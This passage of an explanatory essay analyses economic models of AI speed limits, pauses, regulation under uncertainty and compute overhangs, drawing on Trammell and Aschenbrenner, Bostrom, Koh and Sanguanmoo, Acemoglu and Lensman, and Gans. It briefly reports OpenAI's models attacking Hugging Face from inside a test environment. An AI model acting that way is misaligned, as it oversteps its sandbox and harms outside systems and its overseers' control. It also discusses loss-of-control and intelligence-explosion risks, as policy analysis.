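The model depends on later technology being safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give rising wealth as a reason to expect this. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which pollution has been said to follow as countries develop. Risk falls fast enough for long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption falls steeply enough as people get richer.

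Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the current version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But the gain from speed may be small. In their illustration, where today's hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, a sudden ten-year jump forward in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

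This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one against a speed limit on AI, because it is about an acceleration that moves every technology forward together, including the ones that protect people. The 2024 version includes an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on their own timetable, and there the acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero.

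The disagreement with Gan is largely about whether safety comes from the passing of time or from technological progress. In Gan's baseline, a month of research gives the same protection at any level of capability, so extra months help. In the simplest model of growth, protection arrives only with the next technology, so extra months only add exposure. AI safety probably depends on both time and progress. Researchers learn more from stronger models, as Amodei argues, but a legislature takes about as long to pass a law however capable the models are.

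Step risk may also depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard from new technology as rising with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, total step risk is the same at any speed, as in the worked example. If ζ is 2, going half as fast halves the total. The 20-month climb would then have 0.20 of state risk and 0.10 of step risk, for a total of 0.30, the same as the fast climb, even without any learning. If ζ is above 2, the slow climb has the lower total risk.

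ζ could plausibly exceed 1, because a company in a hurry may test each system less and a government may have several unfamiliar systems to assess at once. But some safety measures cover many projects as easily as one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every risky biological experiment under way at the time. Such measures are a reason to run experiments at the same time. Nobody has an estimate of ζ for AI, though its value could determine whether a slower path lowers total risk, even if safety research turned out to be weak.

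2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage from the current version acknowledging that faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. The growth rate that minimises risk is then finite, though still above zero if there is any state risk. The commentary then tells executives that risk "is outrun", but this does not follow if the safest growth rate is finite.

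The wealth argument's other weak point is its assumption that governments trade consumption against safety sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting failure to do so could reverse their conclusion. Carl Shulman had raised this problem in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft. He argued that countries, however rich they become, may spend on dangerous technology because they fear falling behind their rivals. The July letter describes the AI race in much the same way.

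Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth lowers risk partly because rich societies regulate dangerous technology severely, and growth makes societies rich sooner.

### The people who die while the world waits

A delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligent AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The disease is a state risk, which grows the longer the patient waits, and the operation is a step risk, which the patient takes once. The patient may do well to wait briefly for a better surgeon.

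His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

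The 97% threshold is based only on average life expectancy. Many people would, without miscalculating, refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of dying this year and a 10% chance of living for centuries, even if it raised their life expectancy. The threshold also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, whereas a speed limit only postpones the launch.

Bostrom's later models allow for delay and assume that risk falls as safety research advances. Launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, but when it is higher, some delay is worthwhile, typically less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, because the centuries of extra life then count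 for less.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) worked out an earlier version of this trade-off. As Bostrom summarises it, people should wait until the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the background hazard. How long that takes depends heavily on what counts as background hazard. As a rough calculation, suppose the launch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, another year is worthwhile when it cuts the 20% by more than 0.08 percentage points. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If these ordinary deaths count too, the year has to cut the risk by about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

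That is still a low bar if safety research works as well as Gan supposes. Even if the initial risk were only 5%, a year that reduced it in the same proportion as in Gan's scenario would bring it down to about 2%. A second year would cut the risk by a little over 1 point more and a third by less than half a point, so by this measure people should wait for two years and then go ahead. If research were much less effective, they might be right not to wait at all.

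This calculation probably overstates the harm from a speed limit. It counts everyone who dies during the delay as someone superintelligence would have saved, and it includes no medical progress in that time. Under a speed limit, AI systems would keep improving and researchers could use them to look for treatments, so patients would get some of the benefits before superintelligence arrived.

Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom's advice for many cases is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to advanced capability and pause briefly before they deploy it fully. In Gan's baseline, the best time to pause is at the very beginning. The difference depends on how much more useful safety research becomes as models improve. Gan finds that the best start moves to about month 9 of 18 if safety research triples in productivity as capability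 grows and half of early knowledge is lost along the way. Even then, a 12-month pause leaves a 27% risk if it starts at the later date and 30% if it starts at the beginning, so pausing early adds little risk. Pausing too late adds more, because people then live alongside a very dangerous system during the pause. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people alive now. In a reply to critics of the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He had planned to analyse the timing that best protects humanity's whole future, but set that aside.

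The case for delay is much stronger if future generations count. Extinction would end the lives of the eight billion people alive today and prevent all those that might have followed, while a delay of a few years would barely shorten the future. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, in which he found that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

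## What should a regulator do when the danger is unknown?

In Gan's model, the regulator knows how dangerous each level of capability would be without safety work. Real regulators may not know whether a technology is harmful at all, and the company building it usually knows more than they do and has more to gain from going ahead. Economists who have studied this problem disagree about whether the regulator should slow the company down, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is dangerous.

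### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

People learn by doing when they scale up a technology, either by building a stronger version or by giving it to more users, and watch what happens. They learn by waiting when they keep it at the same scale, which gives slow side effects time to appear and researchers time to run more tests. Scaling up is risky because it may be impossible to undo, while waiting delays the benefits.

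Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. This is a claim about learning by doing, because it implies that people had to build stronger models before they could study the problem. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. If a side effect appears only after millions of people have used a product for several years, neither a brief mass release nor a long trial on a few hundred people will reveal it.

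### A developer with too much to gain

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* includes both kinds of learning. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. The further the developer scales it up, the more society gains if it is beneficial or loses if it is harmful.

If society's payoff in some period is v, the developer's payoff is g(v), where g is increasing and convex and g(0) = 0. Convexity means the developer's share of a gain is at least as large as its share of a loss. For example, an AI company might collect much of the profit from a useful model but pay for little of the damage from a harmful one. The developer still prefers to avoid harm, because g is increasing.

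In each period the developer can keep the level the same or raise it, but can't lower it. The developer sees all the public evidence and may also have private evidence. The regulator doesn't know what that private evidence is or how lopsided the developer's payoff is.

To set the adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out what level it would choose at each date if it ran the technology itself using only public evidence. That level becomes the cap.

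### Two periods and two levels

Suppose a technology can run at a low or a high level for two periods. The low level is worth nothing to anyone. Each period at the high level is worth 10 to society if the technology is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is initially 30%. A developer that moves to the high level cannot go back. After the first period, public evidence arrives whatever the developer has done, and it is equally likely to lower the chance of harm to 10% or raise it to 50%.

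Before evidence arrives, society expects to lose 2 from a period at the high level. After good evidence it expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and after bad evidence it expects to lose 10. The best plan is to wait for one period and move up only if the evidence is good, which is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3.

The developer bears a tenth of the harm, so it loses 3 when society loses 30. If it gains 10 from a safe technology, it expects to make 6.1 per period before any evidence and 3.5 even after bad evidence, so it moves up at once unless a rule stops it. Some developers might gain 20, and the regulator can't tell which kind it faces. The table shows society's expected payoff over both periods, without discounting or tax revenue.

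| Rule | Developer gains 10 | Developer gains 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −4 | −4 |
| Fixed cap at the low level | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled limit: high level allowed in period two | −2 | −2 |
| Tax of 7 a period at the high level | 3 | −4 |
| Tax of 12 a period at the high level | 0 | 3 |
| Adaptive limit: high level allowed after good evidence | 3 | 3 |

A tax of 7 works as intended on the developer who gains 10, because moving up is then profitable only after good evidence. The developer who gains 20 pays the tax and moves up at once. Making that developer wait takes a tax of about 11.6 or more, but any tax above 8.7 makes the other developer give up altogether, so no single rate suits both. The regulator could charge an enormous tax in period one and drop it after good evidence, but this would in effect be a speed limit.

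### The best guarantee

According to the paper's Theorem 1, no other rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit, where the worst case ranges over everything the developer might learn privately and every convex payoff it might have.

The proof starts with a developer who knows only the public evidence. In that case, no rule can do better than a regulator who runs the technology directly, so the value of direct control is the most that any rule can guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that the speed limit always achieves at least that value. A developer who stays below the cap must have seen bad news or want to keep its options open in case bad news arrives. Since the developer is more willing to gamble than society is, any reason that is enough to make it hold back is also enough for society.

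In the example, the guarantee is 3. If the developer privately learned the truth before period two, it would stay at the low level whenever the technology was harmful, and society's payoff would rise to 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. The limit's drawback is that after bad evidence the cap stays low even if the developer knows the technology is safe, because the regulator can't distinguish this developer from one that is merely willing to take the risk.

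*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes an earlier model in which the dangerous state of mind is "weak optimism". The developer is hopeful enough to continue, but society would stop if it held the same belief. Under a tax that rises steadily with the level, the worst case is a developer who learns nothing for a while and then grows just confident enough to continue as long as no bad news arrives, and society's losses in this case have no limit. This is a realistic worry for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because years without a disaster make developers more confident whether or not one is coming.

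The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, as long as doing so is no easier at higher levels. The case for an adaptive limit therefore doesn't depend on whether people use that time to find faults or fix them.

### A rule the regulator would keep

Governments find it hard to bind their successors, and a developer that expects the rules to change may scale up early to influence the next ones. Theorem 2 addresses this problem when the number of possible levels is finite. Among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, apart from variants that add payments too uniform to affect anyone's choices.

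Other rules can match the guarantee. In the example, the regulator could keep the same cap, promise a subsidy of 5 for moving up after good evidence, and still guarantee society at least 3. But a developer who privately discovered that the technology was harmful would move up anyway, because it would lose 3 from the harm and gain 5 from the subsidy. Once period two arrived, the regulator would do better to cancel the subsidy and let the developer act on what it knew. Under the plain speed limit, the regulator would have no reason to change the rule, because the cap is already what it would choose at that point.

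This assumes the regulator still wants what is best for society. An official who gives in to lobbying, or a new government with different aims, could abandon the limit.

### When the assumptions fail

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer knows or wants, but it does need its own estimate of how likely and how large the harm is. If the harm to society in the example were 10 per period instead of 30, the best limit would allow the high level immediately. If it were 100, the limit would stay low even after good evidence. The theorems support a certain kind of rule, but they are compatible with anything from no restriction to a permanent ban.

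In June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They thought the time for any policy action might still be some way off.

Besides technologies that are simply beneficial or harmful, the 2024 model allows one whose best level lies somewhere in the middle, and its main results extend to more than two possible states of the world. But the 2026 proof that private information can only help society relies on harm growing steadily with the level, so it does not cover a technology that is useful up to some point and disastrous beyond it. For such a technology, a cap based on direct control would still be the best response to public evidence.

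Enforcement is more important. The guarantee requires an absolute prohibition above the cap, because a developer who is eager enough will pay any finite fine, though in practice the fine only has to exceed the most any developer could gain. If the regulator can't observe the level at all, the guarantee disappears, and society is back to −4 in the example. If it can observe the level only roughly, it can set the cap lower to be safe and give up some of the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions.

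With several developers, the cap still works if it binds all of them. But society can no longer rely on one developer's caution, because a less cautious rival may move up instead. In the example, this could reduce the payoff from 4.5 back to 3. A rival outside the regulator's reach would be a bigger problem.

The last assumption is that nobody can reverse a technology once it has scaled up. If the developer in the example could go back to the low level, waiting would still be best, because the evidence arrives anyway and the high level is expected to do net harm in the meantime. But if the evidence came only from use, moving up at once and retreating after bad evidence would be worth −2 + 3 = 1, while staying low would be worth 0. If retreat were also impossible, moving up would be worth −4, and the technology should stay at the low level permanently.

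### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assuming that people can learn whether a new technology is harmful only by waiting. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back.

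If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so each quiet year is mildly reassuring. Starting from a probability μ, the chance that the technology is harmful after t years without a disaster is

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous and, if it is, that disaster arrives at a rate of 0.05 a year. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Regulators should therefore let adoption begin in the sectors with the least potential for damage and speed up later. In their model, if the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

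In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's capability, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. Faster improvement also makes the distant future matter more relative to the present, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit.

This result depends on how harm grows. If the damage stays the same size however capable the technology becomes, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), faster improvement speeds up adoption. The same reversal happens in their main model for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They think damage from AI is more likely to grow with capability, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation.

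Their argument is about who uses a technology, and it takes the growth of capability as given. A government could follow their advice while laboratories trained stronger models as fast as they liked. The model also assumes that the new technology grows more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. It therefore cannot represent the very fast economic growth that some people expect from AI.

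Unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might be among the first to use AI that spreads disinformation because it profits from it. A uniform tax delays everyone without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while barring the most dangerous uses until a later date.

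### Finding out by using it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that many harms appear only when people use a technology. In his two-period model, the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period equals the probability of discovering whether AI is harmful.

Let b be the benefit of using AI for one period, d the damage if it is harmful, and μ the probability of harm. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below b/d. If people can learn from use and reverse their decision, immediate full adoption is worth

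b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight on the second period. This is positive whenever μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own calculation.)

In the earlier example, b is 10 and d is 40, which leaves a net loss of 30 when the technology is harmful. The highest acceptable chance of harm is 25% without learning and 40% with learning, if both periods are weighted equally. If the chance of harm is 30%, society should adopt the technology at once to find out whether it is safe, even though it expects to lose 2 in the first period.

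Gans compares first-period adoption with what would happen if learning were impossible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt even without learning.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

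Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for an optimist to be cautious, but they disagree about where evidence comes from. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials but may miss changes in human behaviour. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a short test and still change how people treat each other once everyone uses it. He is mostly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, from which a society can usually recover, so his case for speed does not easily apply to a loss of control.

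### Testing on a few people first

Society may be able to learn from use without exposing everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study beta testing, in which a developer releases a system to a limited group before deciding on a full release. In their model, a test with κ people is certain to produce information, and a smaller test with m people produces it with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is below 1. Small tests are therefore more informative per participant than large ones. If α is 0.5, a test with a quarter as many people is half as likely to produce information.

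The example shows why starting with a small trial is attractive. Suppose evidence comes only from use, but a trial at a tenth of full scale is enough to produce it. The trial loses 0.2 on average, and society then moves up only if the evidence is good, for a total of 2.8. Even if the people in the trial could never go back, the total would be 2.3.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or require a test, and after a test it decides whether to approve or withdraw the system. They also reject taxes, but for a different reason from Koh and Sanguanmoo's. Even a company that must pay for all the damage it causes may release a harmful system if it expects the damage to be small. A tax could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what the company believed, and the company could pretend to be pessimistic to lower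 its bill.

Without regulation, developers in this model run tests, but on more people than is good for society, and they release some systems that the regulator would withdraw. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of a company limiting access to learn about risks.

Their recommendation depends on being able to withdraw a system that fails its test. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, and engineers will still know how to build such a model. Acemoglu and Lensman add that even an ordinary product may be hard to remove once schools depend on it.

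Beta testing also limits harm only if the harm depends on the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it does, which is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, before any public release. Testing such a system on 1% of users would not reduce the danger to 1% of that from a full release. Gans's comparison also assumes that the laboratory is a safe place to learn, which is not true for such a system. Slowing public release would do little to reduce this risk, so a regulator concerned about it would have to limit how quickly developers build and run stronger systems internally.

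## Does holding growth back store up a sudden jump?

A speed limit would probably not slow everything that goes into AI. Factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods while the rule stopped developers from using them to build stronger systems. If the rule ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once, and capability might rise faster than it would have with no rule. People in the field call such unused resources an overhang.

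Similarly, the World Wide Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because people already had computers at home and at work, and many of them had modems (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

### Four kinds of overhang

Most of the debate is about chips. One measure of a chip overhang, from AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), is how much more compute a leading developer could put into a training run if it wanted to and the rules allowed it. If it could use a hundred times as much as in its last run, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. After training, a developer can also use its chips to run many copies of the finished model. A reader of the post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips, but that about eight are enough to run one copy.

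Money is the second kind. Investors could pay for far more compute than developers have, but they are unlikely to do it all at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that they would invest in steps, checking how well each product sold before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, so even a very willing investor can't quickly turn money into a trained model.

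The third kind is methods that researchers know but developers don't use, perhaps because a rule forbids them. The last is unused capability. A company may keep a strong model to itself, or customers may not yet know what a public model can do for them.

Different restraints add to different overhangs:

| Overhang | Pause on training stronger models | Limit on training compute | Limit on new methods |
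|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Grows while factories keep producing | Grows if production outpaces the limit | Developers use the new chips, but could also use them for faster research later |
| Money | Uncertain, since investors may wait or leave | Uncertain | Little change |
| Methods | Grows while research continues | Grows mainly for methods that need larger runs | Grows most |
| Unused capability | Shrinks as people learn to use existing models | Little change | Little change |

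A ban on releasing models that left training unlimited would only build up unused capability. Some restraints store up very little. AI Impacts gives the examples of making compute more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas.

Whether a pause stores up a jump also depends on its details. Under the all-customer pause in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), no chips would sit idle. But companies might generate training data to use after the pause, and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

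### Why restraint might backfire

OpenAI's early strategy relied on a version of this worry. Altman wrote in 2023 that if AI arrived soon, takeoff would probably be slower, partly because the compute overhang would be smaller. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to give the best version of the argument, although neither fully accepted it.

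They concede that a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be ideal, but argue that this combination is unlikely. During the wait, chips get better and cheaper, more companies join the race, and agreement between the leaders gets harder. Takeoff would then start later but go faster. They also argue that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to dangers they can see. It could therefore make sense for the leading company to use up the available overhang now, even if this brought powerful AI closer.

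One reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, whereas companies clearly can make AI arrive sooner. If OpenAI hurried and takeoff turned out to be fast anyway, people would have lost time before takeoff without gaining any during it.

The best-known case against a pause is Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, in which people have little time to evaluate a system and correct it. The price-performance of graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

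A factor of 16 is 1.2 OOMs. At the recent rate of 0.7 OOM a year, developers increase their training compute by that much in less than two years, so cheaper chips alone would store up less than two years of ordinary growth over a decade. The overhang would be much larger if companies also kept buying more chips during the pause.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) warns that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, could set up a sudden jump in AI capability. Under the plan, the US and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building compute, which would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times as fast.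 If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year might take less than a day.

These numbers depend heavily on how much additional compute speeds up research. If research speed rose only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a 10,000-fold increase would make the explosion 100 times as fast, so it would take three or four days, which is still far too little time for anyone to correct a fault.

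Plan A would also build up a stock of unused algorithms. Companies could keep inventing algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones almost immediately. Plan A would counter this by having the parties destroy any compute built since the deal if it broke down, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Forethought doubts that governments would do so. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that growing compute also leaves each side of a treaty less time to respond to cheating.

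How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if that risk were 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the extra chips could create the danger the deal was supposed to prevent. Carlsmith also lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, but still favours building the means to slow down.

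### Old rate or old trend?

A jump can happen only if the restraint ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can catch up. AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities after a year's pause. Growth might resume at its old rate, leaving developers permanently a year behind the old trend, or they might quickly return to that trend. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two, but doesn't know where.

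In Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute doubles every six months whether or not the laboratory may use it for capability research, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. After a year's pause, the laboratory has four times as much compute. If it spends the usual half on capability research, it moves twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause.

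It doesn't stay twice as fast. A laboratory that never paused would also have gained compute during its climb, so the late laboratory's advantage shrinks as it catches up. Suppose the pause comes at the start of Gan's 18-month climb and lasts P months. The climb then ends in month

T = 12 × log₂(2^(P/12) + 1.83).

The 1.83 represents the research needed for the whole climb, and the formula gives 18 months if P is zero.

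| Pause at the start | Compute at restart | Research speed at restart | Length of climb | Delay at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 32 times | 1 month | 43 months |

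In this model, slowing down delays the finish, and the laboratory never fully returns to the old trend. But a long pause makes the growth that follows much faster. After a five-year pause, the laboratory would go from automating software engineering to beating the top human experts in about a month.

A pause that starts later also compresses the most dangerous part of the climb into less time. If the laboratory stops for a year in month 12, the last part of the climb takes 3.3 months instead of six once work resumes.

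This makes the trade-off that Hadshar and Lintz describe easier to judge. A year's pause at the start gives people twelve more months with the weakest system but shortens the climb by 6.8 months. If safety researchers learn equally fast throughout, they gain a net 5.2 months. If they learn more than about 1.8 times as fast during the climb as during the pause, they end up knowing less than they would without the pause. In Gan's scenario, moving the idle capability compute into safety research makes learning during the pause 2.16 times as fast, which raises the threshold to about 3.8 times the pause rate without that compute.

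A reader of Hadshar and Lintz guessed that a month in takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as a month before it. But Gan's pause happens after takeoff has begun, so the difference should be smaller. Researchers would also have what they learn in the pause before the dangerous steps begin, which makes it more valuable than the same knowledge gained halfway through them.

### Reasons to expect less catch-up

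AI Impacts doubts that real developers could make full use of new compute on the day a pause ends, as Gan's laboratory can. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would probably go better if the company had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, because its engineers would have learned from their mistakes. One useful test would be to estimate how good a model as large as GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. The worse it would have been, the less developers can gain from compute alone.

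AI progress also drives further progress, because new models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and help with the research that produces their successors. Gan includes this help with research but assumes that chips keep arriving at the same rate during the pause. Companies with nothing new to sell might buy fewer chips.

The historical record gives some support to this scepticism. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger (2023) looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused a clear trend and rapid growth then returned the technology to that trend. He found no good example.

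The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Jet engines had improved greatly in the meantime, mostly for military aircraft. Once drivers began using them, the record rose extremely quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend before stalling again. A reader suggested looking at navies after the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, but Heninger judged the tonnage data too unreliable to use.

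He suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field when they expect restrictions to last. A pause may also slow progress in the industry's inputs if the industry is their main customer. Builders of fast cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them, but AI is a major market for graphics chips.

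This is decent evidence against treating a jump as the default. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a real AI pause, because there are so few cases in which someone stopped a technology, let its inputs improve and then removed every restriction. Those technologies also couldn't do their own research. Under Plan A, governments would deliberately keep building chips, so Heninger's point about falling demand would not apply.

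### Is a faster finish more dangerous?

A shorter climb leaves people less time to respond, but also less time living with dangerous systems, so it is not automatically worse. This is why an early pause can lower the risk in Gan's model even if safety researchers learn nothing. A year's pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts, but removes 0.201 afterwards because the laboratory passes through the dangerous levels faster. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. If the pause starts after about month 12.8, it raises the risk instead.

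That result assumes speed does not change the total step risk (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation). People who fear a jump largely fear that this assumption is false. If ζ is 2 and Gan's other numbers stay the same, the same pause at the start raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%.

Safety knowledge gained during a pause can easily outweigh the added risk of faster growth afterwards. In Gan's baseline, where research does reduce risk, a year's pause with the freed compute used for safety research leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if the laboratory then raises capability at its old speed. A similar pause that starts six weeks later leaves a 20% chance if the laboratory returns to its usual research share and raises capability faster. The later start probably explains little of the gap, and both figures are far below 75%. A regulator who expected researchers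 to learn a lot during the pause could reasonably accept some catch-up growth.

### Lifting the restraint gradually

The laboratory could also avoid the jump altogether by repeating its old path a year late, as in Gan's main policy. This would take only one eighth of its compute, instead of half, because its total compute has quadrupled.

But it could double its research speed at any moment by returning to its usual share, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so. The restraint therefore has to last for the whole rise in capability. Belrose also notes that phasing out a pause gradually would only partly solve the problem, because the compute that developers may legally use would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. He also doubts that governments would manage a careful schedule.

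AI Impacts recommends thinking about what comes after a ceiling before imposing it, and suggests one that rises gradually instead of expiring on a set date. A court could still strike it down, or a government could drop it in a panic over a rival's progress. But a rule that loosens gradually and automatically at least avoids scheduling a sudden jump. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Stronger models would then become available one by one as they reach that age, rather than all on the same day.

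### Limiting chips as well

In Gan's model, if nobody added compute during a year-long pause, the climb would still take 18 months and would end a year late. If compute doubled in that year instead of quadrupling, the climb would take 14.4 months. Slowing chip production therefore reduces the jump but doesn't eliminate it.

Forethought leans towards having governments start by banning new chip factories and data centres, while developers slowly improve AI through better software. It would then be easier to slow down or stop, because there would be much less spare compute for anyone to use. If the plan went badly, governments could also allow more chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy valuable data centres they had already built.

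The plan has serious drawbacks. Extra compute lets developers run large models that reason in readable text, while better software may push them towards smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. Methods are also easier to steal than data centres, so software progress could help secret projects. Belrose also thinks governments would find it much harder to restrict hardware than AI training, because chips have so many other uses, from games to scientific research.

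### Matching the limit to hardware growth

A less drastic option is to let permitted compute grow about as fast as the supply. If supply grows by G orders of magnitude a year and the rule allows g, the chip overhang grows by G − g each year.

The 0.2 OOM target looks quite good on this measure if spending stays constant. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by only 0.12 OOM a year, so the permitted amount of compute would rise faster than the amount developers could buy. But if total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, supply would grow by 0.6 OOM a year, and the overhang would reach a factor of 100 after five years.

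The 0.2 OOM proposal counts better methods as extra compute. Aguirre cites an estimate for image recognition that would put their contribution at 0.4 OOM a year. If language models improved at that rate, better methods alone would exceed the whole allowance, and developers would have to leave either methods or chips unused.

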